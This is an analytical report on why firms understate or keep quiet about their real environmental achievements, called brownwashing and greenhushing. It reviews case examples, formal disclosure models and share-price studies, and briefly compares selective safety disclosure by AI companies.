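# Brownwashing and greenhushing: why firms understate their environmental performance, and whether AI developers do the same with safety

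## What brownwashing and greenhushing are

Some firms do more for the environment than they tell the public, as the furniture retailer IKEA did for years. In 1993 it helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies responsibly managed forests (IKEA Museum, *Good for the forest*), and it later bought much of its timber from FSC-certified forests. It mentioned none of this on its boxes or in its catalogue. Certification often takes a good deal of money and time and disrupts a company's suppliers. Carlos and Lewis (2018), in *Strategic silence*, a post on the LSE business blog, used IKEA's case to ask why a company would go through this and then forgo the benefit to its reputation by keeping quiet.

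The IKEA case is more complicated than the post suggests. IKEA aimed to use only FSC-certified or recycled wood by 2020, and the National Wildlife Federation, an American conservation group, said it was 85 per cent of the way there in 2018, the year the post appeared. *Flatpacked Forests*, an investigation by the British environmental group Earthsight, traced illegally logged Carpathian timber into IKEA chairs and blamed weaknesses in the FSC label itself, although Earthsight also ranks IKEA's environmental credentials among the best of any large furniture firm. IKEA has since disclosed more about its wood. IKEA (2023) published a map of the 45 markets where its suppliers buy wood, and *The wood we use* gives the certified or recycled share for the 2023 financial year as 97.8 per cent. Carlos and Lewis quote no explanation from IKEA for its earlier silence, so the example illustrates the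 behaviour but is weak evidence of why a firm would choose it.

### The terms

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm's environmental performance look better than it is. In a 2015 definition quoted in the glossary *Greenwashing Terms, Explained*, the management scholars Lyon and Montgomery write that greenwashing "misleads people into forming overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's practices or products. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) refers only to misleading consumers, which is unnecessarily narrow because a false claim can also mislead an investor or a regulator.

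Brownwashing and greenhushing are the opposite of greenwashing. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) uses "brownwash" for communications that understate a firm's environmental achievements. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016), a study of rural tourism businesses, uses "greenhushing" to mean that a business tells the public about fewer sustainable practices than it carries out.

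Many authors treat the two words as synonyms. The Erb Institute's *Why Some Sustainable Companies ‘Greenhush’ — or Brownwash — Their Own Practices*, which summarises interviews at more than 50 North American wineries, applies both words to firms that "understate or hide" what they do. Kim and Lyon themselves are not quite consistent. They list silence separately from brownwashing, but later in the same paper they say that firms that cut their emissions and stayed out of a voluntary government register understated their improvements by saying nothing.

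In this report, brownwashing means reporting an environmental achievement as smaller than it is, and greenhushing means continuing real environmental action while staying silent about it. "Understatement" covers both. The distinction matters because anyone with better records can check a figure that is too low, but an outsider has nothing to check when a firm stays silent.

### Four options for a firm with an achievement

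Suppose a manufacturer cut its emissions by 10,000 tonnes last year. In Kim and Lyon's scheme it has four ways to handle the news:

- It can exaggerate, and claim 15,000 tonnes.
- It can disclose fully, which means reporting the 10,000 tonnes together with whatever went badly, such as a plant where emissions rose.
- It can stay silent.
- It can understate, and report 5,000 tonnes.

Earlier research on greenwashing had covered exaggeration, full disclosure and silence, and Kim and Lyon added deliberate understatement. They also applied the idea beyond environmental performance. A firm under financial pressure might play down its charitable giving or spending on employee benefits, and a firm that has put union members on its board might prefer not to draw attention to it.

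Two concepts from the study of organisations explain much about these choices. One is decoupling, a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Researchers long studied the gap in one direction, where a company announces a policy, wins approval for it and carries it out late or never. Kim and Lyon point out that the gap can also open the other way, with a firm doing more than it says. In their non-environmental example, large financial incentives for executives may please the board and investors but anger unions and the public, so a firm has reason to adopt them without advertising them. Carlos and Lewis (2015), in *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence*, similarly distinguished obtaining a certificate from publicising it, which earlier work had tended to treat as one step.

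The other concept is stakeholder salience, meaning how much attention managers give a group at a given time. According to Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), salience depends on the group's power over the firm, the legitimacy of its claims and their urgency. Shareholders ordinarily have power and legitimacy. When profits collapse, their claims also become urgent, and managers can neglect other groups as a result. Kim and Lyon cite 1993, when poor results led to the replacement of top managers at IBM and General Motors. Environmental groups' claims may become less urgent at the same moment, because a firm that sells less also pollutes less without trying. A growing firm, by contrast, needs permits to build and expand, so it pays more attention to regulators and to local groups with a voice in the permit process.

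Salience matters because audiences disagree about whether a given achievement is good news. A costly cut in emissions may reassure regulators and annoy shareholders. If regulators are more salient to a firm one year and shareholders the next, the firm may exaggerate its cuts in the first year and understate them in the second, even if its managers' attitudes to the environment have not changed.

### How the idea developed

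The idea that firms hide good works predates the current terms for it. In 1985 the management scholar Ullmann proposed that firms may systematically underreport their social programmes to disguise the cost. Shareholders who knew the cost might suspect managers of funding personal causes at shareholders' expense. Ullmann did not test the idea, and Kim and Lyon found that later research had not pursued it.

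People in business noticed the behaviour independently. Makower (2008), an American writer on green business, observed that companies had for years been content "to walk more than talk". He attributed this to the risks they saw in speaking, rather than to virtue or indifference about what the public knew.

The practice got a name at about the same time, in a dispute over greenwashing. The word "greenwashing" had been used since the 1980s or early 1990s, mostly by campaigners, and in 2007 the Canadian marketing firm TerraChoice gave it wide publicity. TerraChoice's teams recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in six large stores, and the firm concluded that all but one of the products made claims that were false or risked misleading buyers. Bob Langert, then head of sustainability at McDonald's, replied on the company's blog that many firms had the opposite problem, saying little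 because they expected only criticism for whatever they said. He called this "greenmuting" and, in imitation of TerraChoice's "six sins", listed six bad reasons for it, including waiting for complete scientific certainty and assuming that few customers care. Makower describes the exchange in *Inside the “greenmuting” paradox*, an extract from *Strategies for the Green Economy*, his 2008 book with Pike. Langert was defending a company that had many critics, so he had an interest in this account of what firms fear, but his list includes most of the motives that scholars later examined.

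Researchers later began to measure these practices. In a November 2014 working paper, published in a journal the following year, Kim and Lyon compared the emission cuts that American electric utilities claimed with the cuts that their fuel records implied. Font and colleagues compared what small tourism businesses in England's Peak District did with what they told visitors on their websites. In *Strategic Silence* (2017), Carlos and Lewis examined whether companies that had earned a place in a well-known sustainability index told anyone about it. The general press took up the term "greenhushing" only after 2022, when the climate consultancy South Pole reported that some companies meant to keep their climate targets quiet. Makower wrote in the Trellis column *Greenhushing* that it was "hardly a new idea".

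Other labels in use include "green blushing", which Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022) prefer in *Why companies might under-communicate their efforts for sustainable development*, and "strategic silence". A reader who searches under only one name will miss much of the literature.

### What counts as understatement

A firm understates its environmental performance when it has achieved something real and deliberately communicates less than it achieved. These conditions distinguish understatement from the many other reasons a firm might have little to say.

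Because the achievement must be real, the definition excludes a firm that is silent because it has nothing to report. It also excludes a firm that has stopped acting as well as talking. If a retailer closes a recycling programme and deletes it from its website in the same month, its words still match its conduct, so this counts as retreat. An outsider can't tell from the deleted page whether the programme has closed or is still running. That takes evidence about conduct from outside the firm's publicity, such as an audit or a record of fuel purchases. Targets are also hard to classify, because a company that keeps quiet about a plan to cut its emissions by 2040 has withheld a promise, and may or may not have achieved anything yet.

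Whether communication falls short depends partly on the audience. Falchi and colleagues describe many degrees between saying nothing and saying everything, and note that a firm may keep quiet towards its customers while its competitors know what it is doing. They cite Toyota, which advertised the fuel efficiency of its cars but did not make much of the fact that its European factories had sent no waste to landfill for several years. Drivers save money on fuel but gain nothing personally from a factory's waste policy, which may be why Toyota publicised only the fuel efficiency. IKEA was similarly silent towards shoppers, though as a founder of the FSC it could hardly have hidden its interest in certified timber from the forestry trade.

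The hardest part of defining these terms is intent. Small firms often do good environmental work but lack the staff or money to report it, and Falchi and colleagues cite evidence that communication costs them relatively more than it costs large companies. Others do not realise that they have done anything worth mentioning. Falchi and colleagues define green blushing as deliberate but allow that it is sometimes involuntary, which stretches the term too far. If every unreported good deed counts, greenhushing becomes nearly universal and explains nothing about strategy. It is better to count only deliberate silence, and the title of the paper by Font and colleagues includes the word "deliberate".

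Even so, the line between being unable and being unwilling to disclose is not sharp. Some of the winemakers in the study that the Erb Institute describes avoided certification and reporting because they found them too expensive or restrictive. They made a choice, but a richer winery might have chosen differently. Intent is also hard to prove, since firms seldom announce that they have decided to stay silent. Researchers have to ask managers, who may describe their own motives too favorably, or look for periods of silence that begin and end when it is convenient for the firm.

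Proof that a firm deliberately said less would not show why it did so. The firm might fear its shareholders or its critics, or it might be keeping a technique secret from rivals.

### Withheld bad news

A firm can also keep quiet about an oil spill, a failed inspection or a rise in emissions. Like greenhushing, this is often deliberate silence, but it makes the firm look better than it is. Publishing good news and leaving out bad news is selective disclosure, a form of greenwashing. It was the most common fault in TerraChoice's survey, accounting for 57 per cent of the claims, and TerraChoice called it the "hidden tradeoff". A package of paper, for instance, may truthfully advertise its recycled content but omit the energy, water and forest land used to make it. Intent is as contested here as it is for understatement. Makower reserved the term greenwashing for intentional misrepresentation,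 doubted that all of TerraChoice's cases qualified, and attributed many of them to sloppiness.

What separates the two kinds of silence is the impression each leaves.

| News | Told in full | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Good (the timber is certified) | The firm looks as good as it is on this point | The firm looks worse than it is: greenhushing |
| Bad (a supplier logged illegally) | The firm looks as bad as it is on this point | The firm looks better than it is: selective disclosure |

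The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence companies. A company that does not mention safety tests it has carried out looks less careful than it is, while one that does not mention an alarming test result looks safer than it is. Calling both "secrecy" would hide this difference.

The labels apply to particular pieces of news, not to whole firms, because one company can keep quiet about both good and bad news in the same year. The two silences can be connected. Makower points out in the Trellis column that a company that talks about what it does right sometimes draws attention to problems the public did not know it had. For example, announcing a cleaner process invites the question of how dirty the old one was. A firm that withholds the good news to avoid that question looks worse than it is on one point and better than it is on another. An observer who knows only about the unannounced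 improvement will think the firm is being modest, when it is partly concealing a problem.

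## Why a firm might withhold good news: the formal models

Economic theory gives a reason to expect greenhushing to be rare. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, all but the worst will do so. This result, called unravelling, holds only under certain assumptions, so when a firm withholds good news, at least one of them must be false. Later models of why firms stay silent differ mainly in which assumption they drop.

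### Unravelling

Suppose three manufacturers cut their emissions last year, A by 30,000 tonnes, B by 20,000 and C by 10,000. Investors know the three figures but not which firm achieved which, and they pay more for a firm with a larger cut. Each firm can publish an audited figure at no cost. If all three stay silent, investors credit each with the average, 20,000 tonnes, so A gains by publishing its 30,000. Investors then credit B and C with 15,000 each, so B publishes its 20,000. Investors can now infer that C cut 10,000, whether or not it publishes.

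The argument works with any number of firms, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains. The audience concludes that a silent firm does not have the best news, then that it does not have the second best, and so on.

Greenhushing is a puzzle because A, the firm with the best news, has the most to gain from publishing and so should disclose first. Withheld bad news is easier to understand. C wants investors to keep crediting it with 20,000 tonnes, and its silence fails only because they work out the reason for it. Earlier theory concentrated on firms in C's position. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models selective environmental disclosure as a persuasion game, in which one player holds verifiable facts and can reveal or withhold them. Such a game can produce greenhushing only if the firm has a reason to withhold good news.

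Several of the assumptions behind unravelling are unrealistic, but relaxing some of them does not explain why a firm would withhold good news. Investors may not know whether a firm has measured its emissions at all. Silence might then mean only that no figure exists, and C can hide among the firms that never measured. Or customers may draw no conclusions from silence and keep giving every silent firm average credit. Both possibilities help C, but neither gives A a reason to keep quiet, since publishing would still raise its credit to 30,000. An explanation of greenhushing has to show that publishing good news is costly or risky for a firm, or that the firm loses little by staying silent.

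### Costs of disclosure

Verrecchia (1983) worked out what happens when publishing has a cost. If many firms have cuts spread evenly between zero and 100,000 tonnes, and publishing costs each of them the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of credit, firms with cuts below 20,000 tonnes stay silent. Investors credit each silent firm with the group's average of 10,000 tonnes, so a firm at exactly 20,000 ends up with 10,000 whether it stays silent or bears the cost of publishing. If the cost doubles, the cut-off doubles to 40,000. Silence is also less damaging when publishing has a cost, because investors can't tell a poor performer from a moderate one that wanted to save the expense.

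However, the firms that stay silent are still the weaker performers. Audit fees and certification charges can explain why a small winery doesn't report a modest achievement, but not why a leading firm stays silent, because a firm with a 90,000-tonne cut loses far more by keeping quiet than it saves.

The best performers will stay silent only if the cost of disclosure rises with the achievement. This could happen if disclosure helps rivals (what economists call a proprietary cost), because the better the technique, the more a firm loses when competitors copy it. Suppose publishing costs a firm a fixed share of the credit it would earn, and investors credit every firm with a cut of 50,000 tonnes when all are silent. If the share is above one half, even a firm with a cut of 100,000 tonnes would keep less than 50,000 by publishing, so nobody publishes. If the share is below one half, unravelling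 is again complete.

The usual example is Levi Strauss. Hilton (2025), in *Greenhush and Greenwash*, cites a 2019 *Guardian* report that a Levi Strauss factory had cut its water use from 316 litres to one litre per pair of jeans and kept the technique a trade secret. Hilton presents this as greenhushing, although Levi's had been publicising its water savings for years. Kaye (2011) reported that the company had cut its water use from about 45 litres a pair to 1.5 litres for most of its jeans. In a press release, Levi Strauss & Co. (2015) announced that it had saved a billion litres since 2011.

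If anything, the early publicity overstated the saving. A fall from 45 litres a pair to 1.5 would save about 2.6 billion litres over the 60 million pairs that Kaye mentions, but he puts the saving at 156 million litres, or 2.6 litres a pair. Either the larger fall was a best case presented as typical, or one of the figures is wrong.

If the *Guardian* had it right, the company kept secret how the factory did it. But undated workshop notes from the conservation group WWF, headed "Open Source Water", discuss how to get more clothing brands to ask for Levi's water-saving finishes, which suggests that the company later shared at least part of the method with rivals. A firm can usually publish a result and keep the method to itself, so proprietary cost explains secrecy about techniques much better than silence about achievements. The exception is a result that reveals the method, or that shows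 competitors that a saving they had thought impossible can be made.

The law can also change how investors interpret silence. *No news is good news* (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2016) models managers who risk a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. They release it early to protect themselves, so investors treat silence as a mildly good sign. A manager with good news can then pay to disclose it, or stay silent and benefit from that inference for free. He stays silent if the market undervalues the firm moderately and discloses if it does so severely. The model explains silence about moderately good news where courts punish concealment, and it implies that the firm loses little by staying silent. As with a fixed disclosure cost, firms with the best news still disclose it.

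### Audiences with unknown preferences

*Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) models a firm that dislikes risk and does not know what its audience wants. In the examples so far, everyone agrees that a larger cut in emissions is better.

Suppose investors could score companies from 0 to 100 on how much they spend on the environment. A company about to sell shares is equally likely to meet a climate-minded fund, which will pay a price equal to the score, or a sceptic, who will pay 100 minus the score. A company at 90 that discloses its score will get either 90 or 10. A company at 10 faces the same gamble with the buyers reversed, and a company at 50 gets 50 from either buyer. If the companies at 90 and 10 both stay silent and are equally common, either buyer expects a silent company to score 50 on average and pays 50. The company at 90 can therefore get a certain 50 by staying silent, instead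 of an even chance of 90 or 10.

The gamble is also worth 50 on average, so a company that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer silence, which is why the theory needs both conditions. Bond and Zeng explain in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post that without risk aversion, firms can still be ranked by what they expect to gain from disclosure, and the top-ranked firm starts the unravelling. With risk aversion, companies with extreme information stay silent while those in the middle disclose. The more the firm dislikes risk, the less disclosure there is. A risk-averse audience leads to more disclosure, because silence leaves it guessing about what it is buying.

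This is the first of these models in which an outstanding environmental performer has a reason to keep quiet about the achievement itself. Bond and Zeng list environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance among the things it explains. Investors can't tell whether a silent company is among the greenest or the dirtiest, so they price a silent green firm the same as the worst polluters.

Disagreement within the audience can explain silence only if the company is unsure which group will matter, though. If it knows that exactly half of its investors want more environmental spending and half want less, it can work out how the market as a whole will respond to any announcement. It then faces no gamble, and unravelling should apply again. The company may well be unsure if the salience of regulators and shareholders changes from year to year.

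The supporting evidence that Bond and Zeng cite comes from other fields. One study found that top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and another found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. These results match the prediction that top performers stay silent, but they don't support the proposed reason, which is uncertainty about what the audience prefers. There is little doubt about that here, since nobody prefers a low-ranked business school or a dirty kitchen. A simpler explanation is that a famous school doesn't need to mention its ranking because applicants already know it.

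### Green firms and brown firms

In the main part of *Greenhush and Greenwash*, Hilton builds a game in which a firm faces both a customer and an investor. The firm is either green (it produces sustainably) or brown. The firm knows its type, but the customer does not. It can make a certified claim to be green, make an uncertified claim, or say nothing. An uncertified claim is cheaper than a certificate, and a certificate costs a brown firm more than a green one because the brown firm has to deceive the certifier.

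The customer buys one unit at a fixed price or buys nothing. Suppose the price is 9, and the product is worth 12 to the customer if the firm is green and 6 if it is brown. Buying is worthwhile when the chance that the firm is green is at least (9 − 6)/(12 − 6), or one half. If the customer believes 60 per cent of firms are green, he will buy from a firm that has made no claim.

The investor's support for green production is a number between 0 and 1, written γ_I. A green firm pays an extra cost *a* to produce sustainably. If it announces that it is green, the investor's support reduces this cost by γ_I. If it says nothing, it pays the full cost. A brown firm that falsely claims to be green and sells its product pays a penalty *K*.

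When the customer buys regardless, the profits are as follows, where *p* is the price, *C* the ordinary production cost and *L* the cost of an uncertified claim.

| Firm | Says nothing | Makes an uncertified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Green | p − C − a | p − C − a + γ_I − L |
| Brown | p − C | p − C − L − K |

The green firm stays silent if the cost of making a claim, *L*, is at least as large as the value of the investor's support, γ_I. If a claim costs 0.4, for example, the firm stays silent when the support is worth 0.3 and speaks when it is worth 0.5. A certificate brings in the same support as an uncertified claim but costs more, so the firm has no reason to get one in this case.

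The brown firm stays silent too, because it already has its sale and a false claim would only bring costs. The customer therefore learns nothing from silence and still believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the firm is green. This makes the green firm look worse than it is and the brown firm look better, but both sell at the same price. Hilton's model avoids unravelling because the price is fixed and the sale is already certain, so a green firm can't earn more by proving that it is green. If it could, it would have a reason to speak.

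The fixed price is a strong assumption. Hilton justifies the customer's preference for green products partly on the grounds that such products sell at a premium in many markets. If a firm could charge that premium once customers knew it was green, staying silent would reduce its revenue, and a green claim could be profitable even without any benefit from investors.

Hilton also describes greenhushing in a market where customers are deeply sceptical. The customer does not buy from a silent firm and would not believe a claim either, so the green firm again compares *L* with γ_I and stays silent to save money. This version is less convincing because the firm pays for production and for being green but sells nothing, and a real firm in that position would leave the market or stop being green. The case also depends on the customer rejecting even a certificate.

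Even where the customer buys, the game explains why a green firm stays silent better than it explains why the firm is green. A silent green firm earns *a* less than a silent brown one, so in time it should switch to the cheaper method. Hilton accepts this and says his explanation is compelling in the short run but not the long run. Something outside the game, such as a founder's convictions or an expected regulation, must have made the firm green.

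The penalty *K* does not affect the green firm's decision to stay silent, because a truthful firm never pays it. A heavier penalty stops brown firms from making false claims. The game therefore leaves out the common explanation of greenhushing, that honest firms fear being taken for greenwashers. It also leaves out investors who actively dislike green spending. Hilton's scale stops at zero, which stands for both indifference and opposition. Extending it below zero for investors who punish green spending would make silence the better choice even if a claim cost nothing.

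### Scrutiny of firms with a good record

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (Li, Moreau and Chan, 2026), a working paper listed for a sustainable finance conference in September 2026, adds the possibility that critics wrongly condemn an honest firm. In the model, firms differ in the quality of their sustainability governance, meaning how well they manage environmental and social risks. Investors can't observe governance directly, but they can see roughly how many sustainability initiatives a firm has, and they think a firm with more initiatives is more likely to be well governed. Let *x* be the probability investors assign to a firm being well governed before it says anything.

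The firm chooses a level of publicity δ between 0 and 1, at a cost of δ²/2. Publicity attracts scrutiny from stakeholders, and for simplicity the chance of scrutiny is also δ. A well-governed firm passes scrutiny with probability α. A badly governed one passes with the lower probability αφ, where φ is between 0 and 1. Badly governed firms copy the publicity of well-governed ones, because doing anything else would give them away. So investors learn nothing from the amount of publicity, only from the result of scrutiny.

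Let s = x + φ(1 − x), so that the overall chance of passing is αs. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, investors who see a firm pass raise their belief that it is well governed from x to x/s. If they see it fail, they lower the belief to (1 − α)x/(1 − αs). A well-governed firm that undergoes scrutiny can therefore expect investors' belief to be, on average,

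G = α · x/s + (1 − α) · (1 − α)x/(1 − αs).

Without scrutiny the belief stays at x. The firm wants investors to think well of it and does not want to spend too much on publicity, so it maximises

(1 − δ)x + δG − δ²/2.

An extra unit of publicity adds G − x to its expected standing and costs δ. The best level is where the two are equal, so δ* = G − x. Substituting for G and simplifying gives

δ* = αx(1 − x)²(1 − φ)² / [s(1 − αs)].

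For example, if a well-governed firm passes 80 per cent of the time and a badly governed one passes 40 per cent of the time, then α = 0.8 and φ = 0.5.

| Belief before scrutiny (x) | Belief if the firm passes | Belief if it fails | Average for a well-governed firm (G) | Best level of publicity (δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.077 | 0.282 | 0.082 |
| 0.35 | 0.519 | 0.152 | 0.445 | 0.095 |
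| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 0.825 | 0.025 |

Publicity rises with the firm's standing until x is about 0.35 and then falls. Since x grows with the number of initiatives, the firms that do most for the environment publicise less than those that do a moderate amount. Li and colleagues interpret this decline as greenhushing.

They explain it by saying that, for a firm with a strong record, the expected harm from a bad verdict outweighs the benefit of further disclosure. Their formula does not support this. Because δ* equals the gain that a well-governed firm can expect from scrutiny, and δ* is always positive, scrutiny never lowers such a firm's expected standing. The gain is just smaller when the firm's record is strong. Investors who are already 80 per cent sure of a firm have little room to think better of it, so the firm in the last row has little reason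 to pay for publicity.

Scrutiny that often condemns well-governed firms discourages publicity at every level of trust. If well-governed firms passed only half the time, and φ stayed at 0.5, the best level of publicity at x = 0.5 would drop from 0.083 to 0.033. In the theory, an accusation of hypocrisy would count as failing the scrutiny.

The decline could also occur because managers mind losing reputation more than they enjoy gaining it. At x = 0.8, the firm loses 0.229 if it fails and gains only 0.089 if it passes, although it is four times as likely to pass. A manager who minds a loss more than about 1.6 times as much as an equal gain would want to avoid scrutiny altogether. At x = 0.2, the threshold is 4.3. So modest loss aversion would keep trusted firms quiet but not little-known ones, much as Li and colleagues describe. However, their model does not include loss aversion, which is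 close to the risk aversion that Bond and Zeng rely on.

A deeper problem with calling the result greenhushing is that greenhushing requires an audience that does not know what the firm has done. Investors in this model already take the firm's initiatives into account, whether or not it publicises them. A firm that cuts back its publicity does so because it has less need to draw investors' attention to its initiatives, not to hide them.

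### The test on listed companies

Li and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,512 companies in the STOXX Global 1800, an index of large listed firms, from 2003 to 2022. They gave each company two scores between 0 and 1 for each year. The disclosure score is based on yes or no answers to 24 questions, such as whether the company has reported on its efforts to reduce greenhouse gases or has endorsed the United Nations Global Compact. The internal score is based on answers to 21 questions, such as whether the company has a committee for social responsibility or uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. They matched each year's disclosure score with the previous year's internal score, which gave them 17,012 observations.

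They then fitted a curve that could bend downwards and found its peak. When they controlled only for differences between years, regions and industries, the peak was at an internal score of about 0.80. It fell to 0.72 when they compared each company with itself over time, and to 0.45 when they also controlled for how much the company had disclosed the year before.

How common greenhushing is depends on which of these figures is right. The average internal score is 0.41, and three quarters of the observations are at or below 0.58. If the peak is at 0.80, greenhushing would be rare, because only a small group of exceptionally active companies would be past it. If the peak is at 0.45, just above the median of 0.42, nearly half of the sample would be past it and greenhushing would be normal. When the researchers reran the analysis with internal scores measured relative to each year's average,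 the last two peaks moved to 0.79 and 0.32.

A curve of this type can bend downwards even when the data only level off. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* avoids this problem in a second analysis, which sorts companies into ten bands of internal score and estimates disclosure separately for each. With the same controls, the two methods give these results.

| What the analysis controls for | Peak of the fitted curve | Band with the most disclosure |
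|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.80 | 0.9 to 1.0, the top band |
| Year and company | 0.72 | 0.9 to 1.0, the top band |
| Year, company and past disclosure | 0.45 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

In the first two rows, disclosure rises through the top band, but at a slowing rate. The peaks at 0.80 and 0.72 come from the shape of the curve, and the banded data show no corresponding fall. Li and colleagues acknowledge the rise and say it agrees with ordinary disclosure theory, in which better firms disclose more.

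A decline appears only when they control for past disclosure. They place the peak in the sixth band, but it falls in the third, seventh, third and fifth in the four versions they estimate, which differ in their other controls. In two of these versions, disclosure is nearly flat from the third band to the ninth and drops only in the tenth. The clearest decline, in the version that also compares each company with itself over time, is 0.028 from the fifth band to the top one. On a 24-item list, that is about two thirds of an item the following year, and under two items if the difference persisted indefinitely.

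Controlling for past disclosure also means that the analysis tests whether very active companies disclose less than their own previous year would suggest, rather than whether they disclose less than other companies. A company that already answers yes to 22 of the 24 questions can add at most two more, while one that answers yes to 12 can add up to 12. The simple adjustment for past disclosure may not capture this limit, so the most active companies could seem to hold back when they just have few or no yes answers left to add.

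The evidence on reputation is similarly fragile. Li and colleagues treat a company with no recorded controversies as having a high reputation, and expect its disclosure to peak earlier because it has more to lose. When they split the sample, the peak does come earlier for these companies, by between 0.05 and 0.13. But in a combined analysis that compares each company with itself, the peak is the same for both groups, at 0.73, or 0.44 after controlling for past disclosure. The measure is also doubtful, because larger companies in the sample tend to have more controversies. A clean record may therefore partly identify smaller firms that get less scrutiny from journalists and campaigners, whereas the theory requires high-reputation firms to get more.

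Another problem is that the internal scores come from a database, now owned by the London Stock Exchange Group, that gathers its information from public sources, largely companies' own reports and websites. If a company sets up a demanding programme for its suppliers and tells nobody, the database is likely to record that it has no programme. The firms that keep most quiet about their work would then look inactive, and the comparison would miss the behaviour it is meant to detect. Kim and Lyon avoided this problem by using the utilities' fuel records.

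## Investors who doubt that green spending pays

Hilton's game has no investors who object to green spending, but they are central to the oldest explanation of understatement. Ullmann suggested that firms underreport social programmes to hide their cost, and Kim and Lyon developed this into a testable theory.

Suppose an electric utility earned $200 million last year and would have earned $220 million had it not switched some plants from coal to gas. Its accounts show a larger fuel bill, but fuel prices and the weather also affect it, so shareholders can't easily tell how much of the increase was voluntary. If the utility announces a large voluntary cut in emissions, they can connect the cut with the lower profit. Some will conclude that the managers spent shareholders' money on a cause of their own, a suspicion that the economist Milton Friedman voiced in 1970. They may sell their shares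 or press for new managers. A manager who expects this has a reason to report a smaller cut, or none. The temptation grows as profits fall, because dissatisfied shareholders ask more questions about where the money went.

The argument works only if investors can't easily see the cost without the announcement and doubt that the spending will pay for itself through lower energy bills, fewer lawsuits or a head start on future regulation. The manager must also find it easier to hide the emission cut than to defend it. In a Georgia Tech press release, researchers advised companies that announce voluntary cuts to explain why they are making them, for example to prepare for future legislation, and what value they expect in return. A manager who can explain the cut convincingly has little need to hide it.

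### How share prices react to green announcements

Most of the evidence that investors punish green spending comes from event studies, which measure how a company's share price moves when news about it appears. Researchers estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then compare its return around the announcement with the expected return. If a share that usually moves in line with the market drops by 0.5 per cent while the market gains 0.5 per cent, its abnormal return is −1 per cent. The method assumes that investors react quickly and that no other news about the company arrived at the same time.

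In *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011) studied companies that joined either of two American programmes. Climate Leaders, which the Environmental Protection Agency started in 2002, required members to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and then set a five-to-ten-year target for reducing them. Ceres, a network of environmental and public interest groups, asked companies to endorse ten general principles. The sample excludes 78 announcements that coincided with other important company news, which left 117 from 1993 to 2008. The following results cover the three trading days around each announcement and exclude the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile.

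| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return | Companies whose shares did worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.00% | 39 |
| Set an emissions target under Climate Leaders | 16 | −1.13% | 12 |
| Endorsed the Ceres principles | 19 | +0.45% (not statistically significant) | 7 |

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that the Ceres principles were too general for investors to work out what they would cost. But an earlier version of their paper reported significant losses for companies joining either programme, so the contrast between the two programmes is less secure than the final version implies.

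Leaving out the autumn of 2008 also affects the result. Including those months changes the average return for all three kinds of announcement together from −0.73 per cent to a statistically insignificant −0.20 per cent. The 16 announcements from those months must have averaged a gain of nearly 3 per cent. Excluding a market crash is reasonable, but an average that changes this much because of 16 cases is not very precise.

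Other details support the idea that shareholders suspect managers of spending their money. The shares of Climate Leaders members fell roughly 0.3 percentage points further for each additional company rule that restricted shareholders' rights. Companies with such rules were also more likely to join, but so were companies whose shareholders had filed more resolutions about climate change. Some shareholders were demanding commitments that others, judging by the share price, disliked. A manager in that position can't please all investors by understating an emissions cut, and has to decide which investors matter more.

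*An empirical investigation of environmental performance and the market value*, by Jacobs, Singhal and Subramanian, covered a wider range of news, including 417 announcements of companies' own environmental initiatives. Kim and Lyon cite its finding that voluntary emission cuts brought an average abnormal return of −0.95 per cent. But in a brief for managers, *How Does the Stock Market React to Announcements of Environmental Initiatives?*, Jacobs and colleagues report no significant reaction to environmental initiatives overall. Share prices rose after companies obtained ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, and after they donated to environmental causes. Voluntary emission cuts were the only type of initiative that lowered share prices.

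The third result that Kim and Lyon rely on comes from China, where they report a return of about −0.8 per cent, on both the mainland and Hong Kong markets, when a privately owned firm won a green company award. Lyon, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *How do investors respond to Green Company Awards in China?*, found that awards between 2008 and 2011 had no significant effect on average, and a significantly negative effect only in some cases. Private firms and firms in low-pollution industries did worse than other winners. They infer that the main benefit of environmental work in China is a better relationship with the government. In slides on the same research, *How Do Shareholders Respond to Sustainability Awards?*, they conclude that investors saw an award to a small, clean firm as a sign of waste and were indifferent to an award to a large, dirty one.

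All three studies found a loss of about 1 per cent, though two found it only for some of the news. Other researchers have found gains. Klassen and McLaughlin (1996), in *The Impact of Environmental Management on Firm Performance*, found significant positive returns after news of strong environmental management, such as awards. *Impact of Environmental Performance on Firm Value for Sustainable Investment* found the same for large American firms when *Newsweek* published its Green Rankings in 2012. In China, over almost the same years as the green awards, Zhang, Wang and Fung (2014), in *Market Reaction to Corporate Social Responsibility Announcements*, found that share prices rose when the newspaper *Southern Weekend* announced companies' involvement in social responsibility, a broader category than environmental work.

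In a newer experiment, He and Xiahou (2025) used public online platforms to raise concerns about environmental, social and governance ratings with the managers of randomly chosen Chinese listed companies. Many companies replied with details of what they were doing, and the companies contacted later improved their performance and published more reports. In the long run, share prices rose after questions about environmental and social matters and fell after questions about governance. Because the companies were chosen at random, the gains can't simply reflect the kind of company that chooses to publicise its work. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of announcing an expensive achievement, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that investors punish companies for talking about the environment.

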